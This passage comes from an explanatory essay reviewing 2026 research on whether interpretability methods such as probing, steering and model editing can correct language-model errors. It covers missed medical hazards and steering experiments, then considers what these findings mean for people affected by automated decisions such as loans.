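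Their explanation is that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it runs, whereas editing depends on where a change will alter the model's output. Each layer adds to what the earlier ones have supplied, so a change in one layer may override information from several others, even if the person making the change doesn't know which layer supplied it.

Nearly all the edits worked, so the researchers did have control, but the experiment shows that this control didn't come from knowing where each fact was stored. Tracing had helped somewhat by drawing attention to the last word of the subject's name, which turned out to be a good place to make the edit. The study covered only short factual sentences in English and two fairly small models, so it leaves open whether tracing would help more with other kinds of knowledge.

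### Missed medical hazards

Correcting a model's mistakes is harder. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to do this using 400 short messages and notes about patients. A doctor wrote half of them, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three doctors judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and the other 256 were harmless.

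When Qwen 2.5 7B had to say whether each case needed action, it missed 79 of the 144 hazards. Yet a probe on its activations could tell hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. Given one of each at random, the probe scored the hazardous case higher 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The researchers then tried four ways of using what they could see to correct the missed hazards. The first used another model, Steerling-8B, designed to let people read and set its values for 33,732 labelled medical concepts. The researchers changed the values of the 20 concepts most closely linked to each kind of hazard.

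The other three methods used Qwen. In one, the researchers trained a program called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into patterns that might correspond to recognisable ideas. Of these patterns, 3,695 were associated with hazards, and the researchers amplified the 20 strongest. In the last two, which the paper calls activation patching and steering, they subtracted the average activations for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and added the resulting direction to layer 22 or layer 23.

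| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Turning up hazard patterns | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, standard strength | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Patching, five times as strong | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering, standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
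| Steering, ten times as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases the doctor wrote. Switching off hazard concepts was the best of the main settings tried on Steerling, but it did more harm than good, and so did switching off concepts at random.

At standard strength, steering made no net difference. A random direction of the same strength corrected seven misses and lost seven detections, so the changes from steering may have been due to chance. The strongest steering raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, but left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At half that strength, a random direction did more harm than good while steering helped, so the improvement was probably real. The counts don't include harmless cases, where strong steering might have caused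 false alarms.

Basu and colleagues conclude that understanding what a model represents doesn't yet allow people to correct it reliably. Their results point that way, but some of the figures should be read with caution. A program judged whether the model had detected a hazard by searching its answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed advice worded differently, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search counted 105 detected hazards instead of 65. About half of the supposed misses may therefore have been correct answers, which no method could have corrected. The steering direction also came from the faulty sorting, so it may partly have represented how advice was phrased.

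The probe's score of 98.2 per cent probably also overstates how well it detected hazards. The doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that detected only whether the doctor had written a case would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The actual probe scored much higher than that, so it must have detected more than the source of each case.

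The study is also weaker evidence about understanding than it first appears. A probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it to answer. Researchers who can't predict how changing the activations will affect the model fail the "what if things had been different" test that Páez applied to people. In that sense, they could see inside the model but didn't fully understand its errors, so the failed corrections mainly support the claim that seeing doesn't guarantee understanding.

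### Why a good direction for reading may be bad for steering

The way to read information from a neural network can differ from the way to change it. Take an imaginary network with two activations. The first equals the length of a customer's review, plus 2 if the review is positive, and the second equals the length alone. Subtracting the second from the first reveals whether the review is positive, because the length cancels out and leaves 2 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

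However, the way to make the network treat a negative review as positive is to add 2 to the first activation and leave the second alone. Pushing the activations along the reading direction would raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1. That also produces a difference of 2, but the network would treat the review as shorter than it is. In a large network, side effects like this could easily spoil the answer.

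In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker looked for this pattern in three language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They tested directions ranging from one designed to read a concept well to the simple difference between averages, which steers better in the imaginary network. The concepts were truthfulness and whether a review was positive. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for reading was.

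Sometimes one direction serves both purposes. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. When they asked it for answers in a standard data format, it always wrapped them in unwanted formatting marks. The researchers could use a single direction to predict whether the marks would appear, and adding enough of it removed the marks from every answer without making any answer wrong.

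The same model often made up answers to questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Its activations separated invented names from real ones perfectly, but adding the direction that best captured the difference made it invent more answers. Turning a second detection direction by 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusals worked better. The model then declined 73 per cent of questions about obviously invented names, 60 per cent of those about plausible invented ones, and only about one in 55 of those about real things.

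Getting a model to decline is easier than getting it to answer correctly. Sadeghi and Becker also steered their models towards "unknown" on factual questions. When a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, steering made it decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often, but only 2 to 5 points more often when it kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even when the model had given it on another attempt.

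A second medical study, Ming Liu's *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), found the same difficulty. It looked at questions that a model answered correctly in at least 60 per cent of attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could identify these errors somewhat better than chance. Liu then tried 29 forms of steering on 1,273 exam questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In three conditions that Liu examined in detail, steering changed between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers, but not in the way Liu wanted, so it influenced the model's decisions without controlling them. The same software could make the model refuse requests, which suggests that a programming fault didn't cause the failure.

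Liu thinks the activations that reveal these errors are also used to answer the question, so changing them disturbs the reasoning too. A more flexible correction, which a small additional network learned from examples, fixed 140 answers and spoiled 104, for a net gain of 2.8 percentage points. Asking the model each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points and does not require looking inside the model.

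Complete access to a much simpler model didn't solve the problem either. For *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues trained a model with only three million weights to solve puzzles in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target. They had produced all its training examples and could check every step of its reasoning exactly. By the end of a solution, a probe could predict quite well whether the answer would be right. But none of the directions they tried consistently made the model reason better, including some they had optimised to make correct answers more likely.

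### The case that interpretability can be useful

All these failures involve particular methods, mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones, and they don't show that looking inside a network is useless. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to take a useful action they wouldn't otherwise have taken, such as improving a model or deciding when to distrust it. They think the field has produced too little of this work, mainly because researchers earn recognition for new methods whether or not anybody can use them. But they argue that several findings have already led to working interventions.

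In one of their examples, researchers studied models that answer questions from a set of documents. They found that a model could give more internal weight to the relevant documents even when it didn't use them in its answer. When they sorted the documents by this weight before the model answered, its answers improved. In another example, researchers calculated which recorded demonstrations helped or harmed a robot's learning. They used the results to choose which demonstrations to train on, and matched or beat the best earlier results with a third of the original training data.

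A third example, the most relevant to the medical studies, comes from Newman and colleagues. They used a model's internal signs of truthfulness to choose which of its own answers to train it on, and the trained model made fewer false statements. They read the activations but didn't try to change them while the model was running. Basu and colleagues suggest that training might succeed where their steering failed, because it can change how the model uses the information it contains, but they didn't test this on the missed hazards.

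Orgad and colleagues also mention ROME, since its designers drew on research into how layers store facts. That example is weaker because the tracing results didn't show which layer to edit. It is still some evidence, because a partly mistaken idea of how a model works led to a method that works.

They set a demanding standard for the field, that a method based on interpretability should do better than simpler alternatives. The main alternatives are prompting (telling the model in ordinary language what to do) and fine-tuning (training it further on examples). They acknowledge that AxBench, a 2025 comparison, found that both often beat interpretability methods at changing what a model writes.

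Newer comparisons are mixed. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting worked better than steering overall. Steering could match or beat prompting when the goal was broad, but did much worse when the goal was more specific. That is a serious drawback for correcting errors, which usually requires a specific change.

But studying how prompts work inside a model has led to better steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt strongly changes the activations for some words and hardly affects others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. Their own method, which imitates a prompt's effect word by word, outperformed earlier steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on a test of giving models a personality. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that the success of steering depended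 heavily on which activations researchers used to calculate the direction. The best ones came from just before the model produced the wanted behaviour. Some of the earlier failures may therefore be due to crude methods that researchers can improve.

Anyone who can write a sentence can prompt a chatbot, without access to its activations or any idea of what they mean. For many purposes, prompting gives an ordinary user more control over what the model writes than a specialist gets by steering its activations.

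### What carries over to laypeople

The researchers' experience suggests that training and access may not be enough. If a lender used a large neural network, published all its weights and taught every applicant to probe them, the applicants might still be unable to say what to change inside it. They would also face a problem like the one with steering, because changing something that predicts repayment, such as how well they dress, wouldn't necessarily make them more likely to repay.

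However, the researchers and the applicant in the loan example face different problems. The researchers could change any activation, but they didn't know which change would work. Better methods may solve that problem. The applicant already knows which changes to the formula would get her approved, but she can't make the lender adopt them. Even if the lender's engineers learn to steer a network so that it ignores how long people have lived at an address, she gains nothing unless the lender decides to make that change or a regulator requires it.

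A lender can also correct one decision without correcting its model. A loan officer who sees proof that an applicant has repaid an old debt can approve the loan even if nobody can find or repair the fault in the network. A nurse who notices a drug interaction that a model missed can phone the patient. Being unable to fix a model is therefore a poor excuse for refusing to reverse a decision that somebody has shown to be wrong.

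Difficulties in correcting a network matter more when the same fault affects thousands of people. A court can order a lender to stop treating women worse than men, but the order won't give the engineers a way to remove the bias from a network. They might retrain it without being sure what else will change, or replace it with a simpler model that they can correct directly. Either would take time, and people would have to review the decisions in the meantime.

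Reading activations can help with that review even when steering fails. In Liu's study, withholding the 40 per cent of answers that a probe rated least reliable raised accuracy among the rest by 5.5 percentage points, to 72.3 per cent. A person would have to deal with the withheld cases. A lender could use a probe to send doubtful refusals to a loan officer, and an applicant could benefit without knowing the probe existed.
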